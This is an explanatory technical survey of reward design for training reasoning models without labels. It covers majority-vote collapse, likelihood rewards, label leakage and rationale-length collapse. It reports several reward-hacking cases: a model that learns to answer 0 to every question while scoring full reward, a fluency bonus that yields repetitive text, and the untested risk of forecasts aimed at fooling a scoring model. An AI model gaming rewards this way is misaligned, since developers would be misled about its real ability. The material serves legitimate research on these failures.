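The two rewards differ only on questions where the majority is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that the rewards differed on 7.5% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to a set of mathematics problems. This low rate of disagreement is one reason the majority-vote reward can help early in training. It trains the model to produce in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by voting.

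Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives what the reward does to a single question. Let the question have two answers, + and −, let p be the model's probability of giving +, and let each update use three samples. Training adjusts z, the log-odds of +. A rewarded + raises z by 1 − p, and a rewarded − lowers it by p. The average effect of one sample has two parts:

- The sample is + with probability p. It earns the reward if at least one of the other two is also +, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². This contributes p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²].
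- The sample is − with probability 1 − p, and it earns the reward with probability 1 − p². This contributes −p(1 − p)(1 − p²).

The sum is the average push on the question:

F = p(1 − p)[p² − (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. On average, each update therefore moves the model towards the answer it already favours, until it gives that answer every time. If + is the right answer and p starts at 0.4, F is −0.048, and training drives the right answer's probability towards zero. Larger groups and GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, push in the same direction. When p is close to one half, a few chance draws can still change which answer the model favours.

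Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, by a vote of 64 samples, from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's vote. Training on some questions must have improved answers to others, because otherwise the trained model could have done little better than that vote.

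### Full reward for answering 0

The influence of one question on another can also be harmful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several small models with the majority-vote reward. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, its final answer was 0 for every question.

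The rationales were still sensible. On a question about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant k, the model correctly derived τ₀/k but again answered 0. Both responses got the full reward because all the sampled answers agreed.

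This case is the reverse of a false positive, because the rationale reaches the right result and the model then discards it. A reader might infer from the rationale alone that the model could still do science, and from the reward that it was always right. An outcome reward would have given neither solution any credit.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model could earn a high reward under majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. The reward approaches its maximum as the model collapses, so developers can't use it to detect the failure. They can instead test the model on a few labelled questions or check whether unrelated questions are getting the same answer.

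In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved stably under the majority-vote reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Two papers from October 2026 examine how questions affect one another during training, one to explain success and the other to explain collapse. Wilson and colleagues start from the fact that a training update is the sum of vectors from many questions. Each vector is the change to the model's parameters based on that question's rewards. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, it adds an error to that question's vector.

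Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. If 256 questions each contribute an error of size 1 in a random direction, the total error has a size of about 16, the square root of 256. If each question also contributes a component of only 0.15 in a common direction, these components add up to about 38. A small shared signal can therefore outweigh much larger errors, provided the errors share no direction of their own.

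To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded the vector for every response to a batch of mathematics problems, then calculated the update each reward would produce from those same responses. They tested five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the majority-vote update and the known-answer update was between 1.00 and 1.01 for every model. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and the small excess is estimation error.

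A question's own vector accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. On 82% of them, the combined update still made the right answer more likely, because the other questions' contributions outweighed that of the wrong majority answer.

Wilson and colleagues changed the reward in controlled ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the estimated cosine at 1, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. At about 30%, the rule-based flips lowered it to −0.13, reversing the direction of the update.

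The comparison leaves out some of the questions on which majority voting is most likely to do harm. If all 16 sampled answers to a question are wrong, the known answer gives no signal, so Wilson and colleagues could not include that question. Majority voting may still reward one of the wrong answers. On Qwen3-4B-Base, 92 of the 256 questions dropped out because the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

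The training runs do include such questions. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with each reward. They tested the results on MATH-500, which was almost entirely separate from the training data. After 20 steps:

| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy by a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
| Majority-vote reward | 23.7 points | 77.2% |
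| Known-answer reward | 26.2 points | 84.5% |

The majority-vote reward produced 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Still, among the hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of these had a correct one afterwards, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

The final models differed even though the updates were nearly identical at each step. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so insufficient cancellation within a batch does not explain it. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, which may help explain the gap. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the known-answer updates. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors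 would.

### How questions pull one another to the same answer

In a 2026 study of label-free training, He and colleagues reported that runs with up to 128 questions were stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Ding's explanation uses a simplified model in which every question has two possible answers. Each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all questions towards the same answer. In a language model, the shared parameter could be a bias towards a particular number.

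At first, half of the questions lean towards + and half towards −, so their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. Random sampling then tips the balance slightly, say towards +. While the questions are still undecided (p between 0.21 and 0.79, with three samples per update), this shift strengthens the push from those leaning + and weakens the push from those leaning −, so the imbalance grows. Once most questions are outside that range, the effect reverses and the imbalance shrinks.

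The outcome depends on which happens first. A question's own parameter changes only when the question comes up, but the shared parameter receives a push from every question. With more questions in the training set, each takes longer to settle, and the imbalance has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F₀))

Here δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F₀ is the push on a question at its starting confidence, and F* is the largest value the push can take.

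In simulations with λ = 0.1 and p starting at 0.62 for each question's favourite answer, the threshold was about 536 questions. Accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80% below the threshold, but above it the reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to chance. Doubling λ cut the threshold to less than a quarter, while the number of questions per update hardly mattered. Questions that started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

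Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network collapsed to a single answer more often with more training questions and with greater initial uncertainty. A second version, built so that no parameter could shift all answers the same way, never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias to this version, it collapsed too, in virtually every run once the bias was strong enough. This is good causal evidence that collapse requires a shared direction.

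The theory was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions from measurements of the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of its 42 runs, although the theory predicted almost no risk.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both papers identify errors shared across many questions as a danger. Wilson and colleagues find that wrong votes share almost no direction early in training, and they expect majority-vote rewards to fail where errors do share a direction. Ding describes how a shared direction can grow from a negligible imbalance. Such an imbalance could at first be too small to affect Wilson and colleagues' measurements.

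The experiments also differ greatly in length of training. Twenty steps of 256 questions use 5,120 questions from a set of about 29,000, which is less than one pass. In Ding's simulations near the threshold, the outcome was settled within about 100 passes. The collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed came in between. If that run used their usual batch of 64 and the 1,024 questions of their main comparison, 500 steps amount to about 31 passes.

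Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions so that errors do not accumulate, while in Ding's model a larger training set makes collapse more likely. The two are compatible if training stops early. An imbalance has little time to grow when a large set is used for less than one pass, but much more if training continues until every answer has settled. The number of possible answers also matters. Ding's questions have two, so wrong answers necessarily coincide across questions, while wrong answers to varied mathematics problems are usually different numbers.

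Neither paper establishes what happened to the model that answered 0. A bias towards one number fits Ding's description of a shared parameter, but nobody has measured such a direction growing in a full-sized language model. Repeating the measurements of Wilson and colleagues throughout a run that eventually collapses would test this directly. If Ding is right, the errors should begin to share a direction well before accuracy falls.

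### Two-stage voting and other remedies

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, try to make the vote itself more reliable. The idea is that a right answer should survive a disturbance to the model better than a popular wrong one. Each training step has five parts:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. A temporary copy of the model takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely, and then writes 16 more solutions.
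3. Each answer gets the harmonic mean of its two shares, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), and the answer with the highest value becomes the target.
4. Solutions that match the target earn 1, and solutions that match only the original majority earn 0.5.
5. The update always uses the first 16 solutions. It adds those from the altered copy only if the model's recent answers have mostly agreed.

Suppose that 60% of the first solutions to the ticket problem give 72 and 40% give 48. In the altered copy, the share for 72 falls to 20% and the share for 48 stays at 40%. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 0.30 for 72 and 0.40 for 48, so 48 becomes the target even though 72 was more common among the first solutions.

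Du and colleagues trained three models on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Two-stage voting | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

Two-stage voting helped the Llama model most. Ordinary majority voting lowered that model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.1% to 71.8%, while two-stage voting raised it to 79.1%. Two-stage voting added a point or less on the Qwen models.

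The harmonic mean contributed little of this gain. When Du and colleagues replaced only the harmonic mean with the original majority, the average for Qwen3-8B-Base on five benchmarks fell just from 56.3% to 56.0%. Using the altered copy's solutions in every update, instead of only when answers mostly agreed, lowered the average to 53.4%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when both stages favour the same wrong answer. Training lasted only about 220 steps (two passes through the data at 128 questions per step), so the experiment doesn't show whether two-stage voting prevents a collapse that begins after 500 steps.

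Zhang and colleagues instead base the reward on how the model's most likely answer changes during the reasoning. At each point in a rationale, their method checks which of the sampled answers the model would be most likely to give if it stopped there. A rationale scores well if its own final answer is the most likely one at most points, and if the last point where another answer is more likely comes early. Correct rationales showed this pattern more often than incorrect ones on MATH and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500 when trained with this reward and 51.8% when trained on known answers.

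But the main part of the reward is calculated jointly for all rationales with the same final answer, so A and B still receive the same amount. A rationale also gets a perfect score if the model had settled on its answer, right or wrong, before writing anything. To keep the samples varied, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable steps.

Ding targets the shared bias directly by adding a bonus for variety among the answers to different questions. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse without reducing accuracy. In the small Transformer, the bonus kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the model came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. A check for repeated answers across questions would miss that kind of failure.

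Another precaution might be to take the votes once, from the original model, so that the targets cannot change during training. Wilson and colleagues found that these fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but reproduced far less of the update that known answers would give.

Preparing the model before reinforcement learning may matter more than refining the vote. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama-3.2-3B model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. Majority-vote training then improved its results on mathematics and science benchmarks, but it did not do so when the model had been fine-tuned on only the final solutions to the same problems. Training on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning increased the gains, but only when the fine-tuning included reasoning traces. This preparation still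 partly depends on known answers, which Rahman and colleagues used to select the traces.

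## Scoring by how likely the rationale makes the answer

Some known answers are hard for a program to match against a model's answer. For example, a dataset may record one proof of each theorem, and a model's correct proof may share hardly a sentence with it. Likelihood scoring avoids this comparison. A program replaces the model's final answer after the rationale with the known answer, then reads off the probability the model gives to each token (word or word fragment) of the known answer. This takes a single pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate an answer.

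### Fluency, answer likelihood and gain

Let x be the question, r the rationale and a* the known answer. "Likelihood" can refer to three different quantities:

- Fluency, log p(r | x), is how predictable the rationale's own words are.
- Answer likelihood, log p(a* | x, r), is how probable the known answer is after the rationale.
- Gain, log p(a* | x, r) − log p(a* | x), is how much the rationale raises the log-probability of the known answer.

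Fluency is a poor target for training. In one experiment, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for predictable text to the reward for following instructions. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but rated response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict. The bonus applied to whole responses, but rewarding predictable rationales could make them repetitive too.

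Answer likelihood and gain rank the rationales for one question identically, since p(a* | x) is the same for all of them. Their rankings can differ when the rationales come from different questions. For example, a rationale that raises the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.95 has a high answer likelihood but a gain of only 0.05.

In the ticket problem, suppose the model gives 48 a probability of 0.05 right after the question, and 0.60 after the first two lines of rationale A, which stop before the final addition. The gain is ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat gained multiplies the probability by 2.72. If rationale D lowers the probability of 48 from 0.05 to 0.01, its gain is −1.61 nats.

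### Conditional V-information

The average gain over a dataset estimates a quantity called conditional V-information. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, use it to evaluate rationales. V is the family of models that may do the predicting, such as every possible setting of one network's parameters. The V-entropy of the answer Y given some information C is the lowest average surprise that any model f in the family can achieve:

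H_V(Y | C) = min over f in V of E[−log f(y | c)]

The information that a rationale R supplies beyond the question X is the drop in this entropy:

I_V(R → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

The restriction to a family of models is essential because the ticket question fully determines its answer, so under the ordinary definition of information no rationale could add any. But a limited model may be unable to work out the answer from the question alone, and a rationale that does part of the arithmetic makes the answer easier to predict. The score therefore depends on the model, and a rationale that is informative to a small model may add nothing for a large one.

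Researchers estimate V-information by training one model to predict the answer from the question alone and another to predict it from the question and rationale. An example's pointwise V-information is the second model's log-probability for the answer minus the first model's.

### Information gain step by step

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, apply pointwise V-information to single steps. The informativeness of step i is the rise in the answer's log-probability when a model reads that step after the earlier ones:

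gainᵢ = log g(â | s₁, …, sᵢ) − log g′(â | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here g and g′ are the two trained models, and â is the answer the rationale reached, which need not match the known answer. The method therefore works without known answers, but it rates the only step in D as highly informative about 72.

Suppose the probability of 48 rises from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.60 and 0.99 over A's three steps. The gains are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.50. The method scores a rationale by its smallest gain, so A gets 0.50. If A also included "There are six people in the party", its score would fall to about zero, even though the statement is true.

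Validity needs separate metrics. The method splits each step into premises and a conclusion, then uses a small language model to estimate how likely the premises are to imply the conclusion. It also checks for contradictions with the question or earlier conclusions. For example, one rationale about what keeps the Moon orbiting Earth begins with the conclusion that the Moon and Earth are both planets. That step is invalid and does not help reach the answer.

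Prasad and colleagues tested the metrics on science derivations from EntailmentBank into which they had inserted errors. For hallucinated content, the metrics' best correlation (Somers' D, as before) was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ROSCOE. For irrelevant sentences it was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for ROSCOE, but ROSCOE did better on verbatim repetition, with 0.83 against 0.66.

The results were much weaker on rationales that models had written. The best correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36 on GSM8K and 0.22 on DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs. SocREval, the GPT-4 prompt described earlier, reached 0.82 on GSM8K. Information gain is more useful for finding steps that contribute nothing than for grading a rationale overall.

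### Rationales that give the answer away

A rationale can score well just by stating the answer, which researchers call label leakage. If a rationale consisting only of "The answer is 48" raises the probability of 48 to 0.99, its gain is 2.99 nats, compared with 2.48 for A's first two lines. The complete rationale A can't score much higher than 2.99, because it ends in the same number.

Leakage is most serious when the writer of the rationale knew the answer, as with human explanations or the hinted rationales in STaR. A model in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't see the answer, so a rationale that merely asserts one scores well only if it happens to be right, which is the familiar problem of false positives.

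*REV* (2022) measures how much information a rationale gives about the answer, then subtracts the information in a "vacuous" rationale. The vacuous rationale is a sentence that just combines the question and the answer. Jiang and colleagues object that this sentence often determines the answer, which leaves no uncertainty for a real rationale to remove. LAS, another method, sorts rationales by whether a model can guess the answer from the rationale alone, then gives both groups equal weight. It is undefined when the model can guess the answer from every rationale.

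RORA, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, trains an evaluator to ignore the leak:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and a program finds the words it relies on. Such a model can hardly reason, so these words are probably giveaways.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, for example by changing "The answer is True" to "The answer is False".
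3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on features that differ between them.
4. The score is the evaluator's gain over a model that sees only the question.

On the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, the average scores were:

| Rationale | Plain gain | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
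| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The bare answer | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Without a defence, a rationale that only states the answer gets close to the maximum gain, which is ln 2 (0.69) for a model that starts at even odds on a yes/no question. RORA ranks the facts highest, and adding the answer barely changes its score. It also ranked four rationale-writing models in the same order as human raters did, but its correlation with the ratings of individual rationales was only 0.36 (REV's was 0.05).

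Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA does not directly address whether a rationale is factual or consistent. Rationale B, for example, remains informative even without the number 48, because "4 children at $12" still leads a model to 48. Mathematics poses a further difficulty, because a valid derivation normally ends by stating its result, so a defence that discounts the result also discounts part of the reasoning.

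A simpler defence can be used during training. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that other models can solve them more easily. To stop the model from writing the answer into the question, it applies a penalty whenever the rewrite makes the known answer more predictable by more than a set factor. For a one-token answer, the increase is the answer's probability after the rewrite divided by its probability before. The same ratio is 12 for A's first two lines and 19.8 for "The answer is 48", so a threshold of 15 would separate them.

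The same threshold would work badly for rationales. The complete rationale A would also exceed it, so the threshold would penalize successful reasoning. On an easier question, where the answer starts at a probability of 0.40, a bare assertion of the answer can raise that probability by a factor of at most 2.5, so the threshold would miss the leak.

### Formulas for likelihood rewards

A likelihood reward uses the probability of the known answer to train the model that wrote the rationale. Let the answer have m tokens, and let pₜ be the probability of token t given the question, the rationale and the answer's earlier tokens. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards the probability of the whole answer. *RLPR* (2025) averages the token probabilities instead, and *NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on perplexity, a measure of how unsure the model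 is per token. The last column shows each quantity for a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ | 0.09 |
| Log-probability | Σ log pₜ | −2.41 |
| Average log-probability | (1/m) Σ log pₜ | −1.20 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | (1/m) Σ pₜ | 0.50 |
| Perplexity (NOVER; lower is better) | exp(−(1/m) Σ log pₜ) | 3.33 |

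Averaging the token probabilities keeps a single unlikely token from lowering the reward much. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.001, the average probability is still 0.89, while the probability of the whole answer is below 0.001. This is helpful when the unlikely token is a choice of wording, but harmful when the token changes the answer's meaning, as a minus sign does.

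VeriFree's reward is the probability that the model would produce the known answer if it sampled one after the rationale. On average, this equals the reward from an exact-match check, but without the random variation from sampling the answer. Unlike a good answer checker, it gives no credit for correct answers that are worded differently, such as "48 dollars".

The logarithm changes which examples drive the training. Writing p for the probability of the whole answer, the two gradients are:

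- Probability: E[ p · ∇log π(r | x) + p · ∇log π(a* | x, r) ]
- Log-probability: E[ log p · ∇log π(r | x) + ∇log π(a* | x, r) ]

In each line, the first term changes how often the model writes the rationale, and the second trains it to write the known answer after that rationale. If the score is the plain probability p, both terms almost vanish when p is tiny. If the score is the log-probability, the second term has full weight whether the rationale is good or bad, and amounts to ordinary training on the known answers.

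### Group rewards

A model's overall chance of giving the known answer is the average of p, the probability of that answer given a rationale, over all the rationales the model might write. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) aims to raise the logarithm of this average. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p is never higher than the logarithm of the average. For two equally likely rationales that give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of the logarithms is −1.20 and the logarithm of the average is −0.69.

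The method in that paper, JEPO, narrows the gap by scoring G rationales together:

R(r₁, …, r_G) = log [ (1/G) Σ p(a* | x, rᵢ) ]

Each rationale's credit is the group's reward minus the reward the group would get without it. In the example, the good rationale gets log 0.5 − log 0.1, or +1.61, and the bad one gets log 0.5 − log 0.9, or −0.59. If each were compared with the other under the plain log-probability reward, they would get +2.20 and −2.20. JEPO therefore penalizes a failed attempt less when another attempt in the group succeeded.

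*RLP* (2025), which applies a related reward to next-word prediction in pretraining, proves that the gap between the two quantities closes exactly when the answer's probability is the same after every rationale. That happens if the model ignores its rationale or always writes the same one, so the bound alone does not require the model to reason.

### Long answers make plain probability vanish

A proof of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an overall probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. If a better rationale raised each token's probability to 0.91, the proof would be nine times as likely, but VeriFree's reward would rise by only about 6 in a billion. The log-probability would rise from −21.1 to −18.9, a difference that training can easily use.

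GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which could in principle magnify the tiny differences in reward. But implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, which can keep the differences small. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which only subtracts the average reward of the other samples, so the differences stayed tiny.

### Results on short mathematical answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two models with three billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For short answers they used MATH and DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems. The results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two runs with 32 rationales per question, were:

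| Training | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity of known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Outcome reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Known answers only, no rationale | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

When the model always chose its most likely token, the rewards performed almost equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that every likelihood reward slightly beat the outcome reward at this group size, but their table shows log-probability 0.4 points behind for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four rationales per question, the ranking of the rewards varied across settings. Some of the large gain over the untrained model may come from learning the expected answer format, because the evaluation required an exact match.

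When answers were sampled, Llama scored 6.7 points lower on MATH with the log-probability reward than with the outcome reward, and Qwen scored about 13 points lower on DeepScaleR. The logarithm penalises confident errors very heavily. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log-probability but only 0.0099 to the probability itself. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. The outcome reward does not encourage a model to spread its probability like this.

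The known answer had a lower perplexity after log-probability training (2.2) than after training on the answers alone (2.6). The rationales thus helped the model predict short answers, whether or not they improved accuracy.

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compared outcome and log-probability rewards on small Qwen2.5 models, using training questions from several subjects. Average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks was 31.5% with either reward. On four tests of general knowledge, it was 36.4% with the log-probability reward and 34.6% with the outcome reward.

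The full method also gives each token of the rationale its own credit. A token gets more credit the more likely it is when the prompt contains the known answer, compared with its probability under the original model when the prompt does not. The averages rose to 34.0% and 37.0%, but more than half of the first gain over the log-probability reward comes from AMC23, where the ten-point rise is four problems. The extra credit could also favour reasoning backward from the answer, as STaR's hints did, because B's "4 × 12" becomes more likely when the prompt contains the answer, 48.

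### The collapse of rationale length

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 theorems with proofs and a similar number of general instructions with written responses. On the proofs, the Llama results were:

| Training | Perplexity of known proof | Rationale length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
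| Known proofs only, no rationale | 3.04 | 5 |

As expected from the arithmetic, the model learned nothing from training with plain probability. Training with log-probability did as well as training directly on the proofs, but only by cutting the rationale to nine tokens, most of them formatting. The rationale shrank in the same way with Qwen and on the general instructions. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts one particular proof, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of these models wrote valid proofs more often.

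Part of the cause was present before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 rationales for each of 100 questions from the untrained model. Within each question, shorter rationales tended to give the known answer a higher log-probability. For the proofs, this correlation almost disappeared when the data were pooled across questions, but reinforcement learning compares rationales for the same question, so it pushed the model towards short ones. For questions with short mathematical answers, rationale length fell in the same way and then recovered.

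They offer two hypotheses for why it didn't recover on proofs:

- Long rationales may take longer to improve, because it is harder to work out which of many tokens earned the reward. But then the dip should also occur with plain probability on short answers, and it doesn't. Rewards that keep rationales long should also have helped.
- The model may do its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer. A short answer has too few tokens for that, so a written rationale remains necessary.

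A rationale may also add little because of how likelihood is measured. When the model predicts the 100th token of a proof, its context already includes the first 99 tokens of the correct proof, which contain most of the reasoning a rationale could have supplied.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies. A penalty for short rationales and a penalty for departing from the original model both kept rationales longer, but each made the proofs harder to predict. The third remedy was a "warm start", which first trained the model to predict proofs placed after its own rationales. Rationales then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still did no better than one trained on the proofs alone.

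*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports the opposite for JEPO, which eventually overtook direct training on long answers. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, training in that experiment ran about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Rationales may need that much training before they help with proofs. A long run comparing JEPO with plain log-probability would show whether the group reward or the extra training made the difference.

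### Long rationales make the scores converge

Likelihood rewards can also fail when the rationale, rather than the answer, is long. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the known answer's probability after rationales of increasing length on two multiple-choice science and general-knowledge tests. As the rationales got longer, the probabilities for rationales with right final answers and those with wrong ones moved closer together. The probabilities also varied less within each group of rationales for the same question. GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain, even if they have little to do with quality.

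Kao and colleagues give a theoretical explanation. The log-probability of the answer given the rationale is the log-probability of the rationale and answer together, minus that of the rationale alone. Long texts of equal length from the same model tend to have similar log-probabilities, so this difference should also vary little.

However, the proof also requires the deviations from these typical values to nearly cancel. For two rationales of equal length, the difference in the answer's log-probability is exactly the difference in those deviations, so requiring them to nearly cancel comes close to assuming the result, and the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

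RLPR already discards questions whose rewards vary too little, but only after paying to generate all the rationales. Kao and colleagues change the training in two ways:

- Before generating anything, they append "In short, the answer is" to the question and measure the model's uncertainty over the next three tokens. They skip the most uncertain questions more often, because those tend to produce rewards that converge.
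- If all the rationales in a group are long and give the answer similar probabilities, they penalise the longer ones.

Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on seven benchmarks rose from 56.2% with RLPR to 58.0%. After 320 training steps, the model had generated 62% fewer tokens. But accuracy on the science test GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao and colleagues suggest that skipping uncertain questions and favouring short rationales may limit what the model learns about hard problems. The length penalty also does not fix the underlying weakness, because it depends on how long a rationale is and not on whether it is valid.

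### Scoring continuations of mathematical text

Likelihood can score models on text that nobody has turned into questions and answers. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, took 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers and cut each one off partway through. A model reads the preceding 10,000 characters and the start of the equation, reasons privately, and writes a forecast of the rest. A separate scoring model reads the equation completed with the forecast, followed by the start of the same equation again. The score is the average log-probability per token that the scoring model then gives the true ending, minus the same average under a control condition.

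This scores only the forecast that the reasoning produced, not the reasoning. If the forecast states the true ending, that counts as success instead of leakage, because the forecasting model never sees the ending and so must have predicted it.

Ranard counts any token's log-probability below −2 as −2. Without this limit, a nearly correct forecast can score worse than a vague one. After several tokens match the forecast, the scoring model assigns high probability to the rest of it, so one deviation lowers the score sharply, even if the two forms are mathematically equivalent. When the true ending is X + A + B, a forecast of X + B + A scores −0.71 per token without the limit and −0.41 with it, compared with −0.01 for an exact forecast.

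The main control replaces the forecast with an equal allowance of text from just before the equation. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the gains over this control were:

| Forecasting model | Least reasoning tested | Most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.166 (none) | 0.201 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.178 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.080 | 0.108 |

Scoring with Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from another company, produced the same ranking. More reasoning helped every model, but GPT-5.5 achieved over 80% of its best gain with no reasoning. Much of the score therefore reflects familiarity with how such papers are written. Ranard notes that the benchmark doesn't separate this familiarity from mathematical inference.

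A model trained on this score might find ways to raise it without forecasting anything, for instance by copying useful context or by putting the scoring model in the right frame of mind for equations. Ranard tested for such shortcuts with stronger controls, measured here as gains over an empty forecast:

| Text given to the scoring model | Gain |
|---|---|
| Recent context, same length | 0.096 |
| Recent context, three times the length | 0.164 |
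| Recent context, with the scoring model fine-tuned to use it | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The true ending | 0.569 |

The fine-tuned control is hard to beat because training adapts the scoring model to the task far more thoroughly than a short text could. On papers held out from fine-tuning, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat it by 0.082, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not beat it. Context and priming alone are therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's result. Ranard did not train any model to maximise the score, so a strategy that combines a real forecast with tricks aimed at the scoring model remains untested.

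Longer passages were harder to score. When models forecast about 1,800 characters of mixed prose and equations, the gains were largest at the start of the passage and shrank as the scored portion grew. Differences between GPT-5.5's reasoning settings also became less clear, because a longer passage can continue in many acceptable ways and the score compares the forecast with only one.

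## Testing whether the answer depends on the rationale

Likelihood scoring usually measures the probability of an answer once, after the full rationale. Measuring it at earlier points shows how soon the model could have given its answer. A program cuts the rationale at successive points, adds text that ends the reasoning and a prompt for an answer, and records the probability of the answer that the model gave after the full rationale. That answer need not be correct, because the test measures whether it depends on the rationale.

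In the ticket problem, the probability of 48 was 0.15, 0.60 and 0.99 after the three lines of rationale A. Suppose a second model writes the same three lines, but its probabilities are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Its probability is high after the first line and barely changes afterward, which suggests that it was already high before the model wrote any working.

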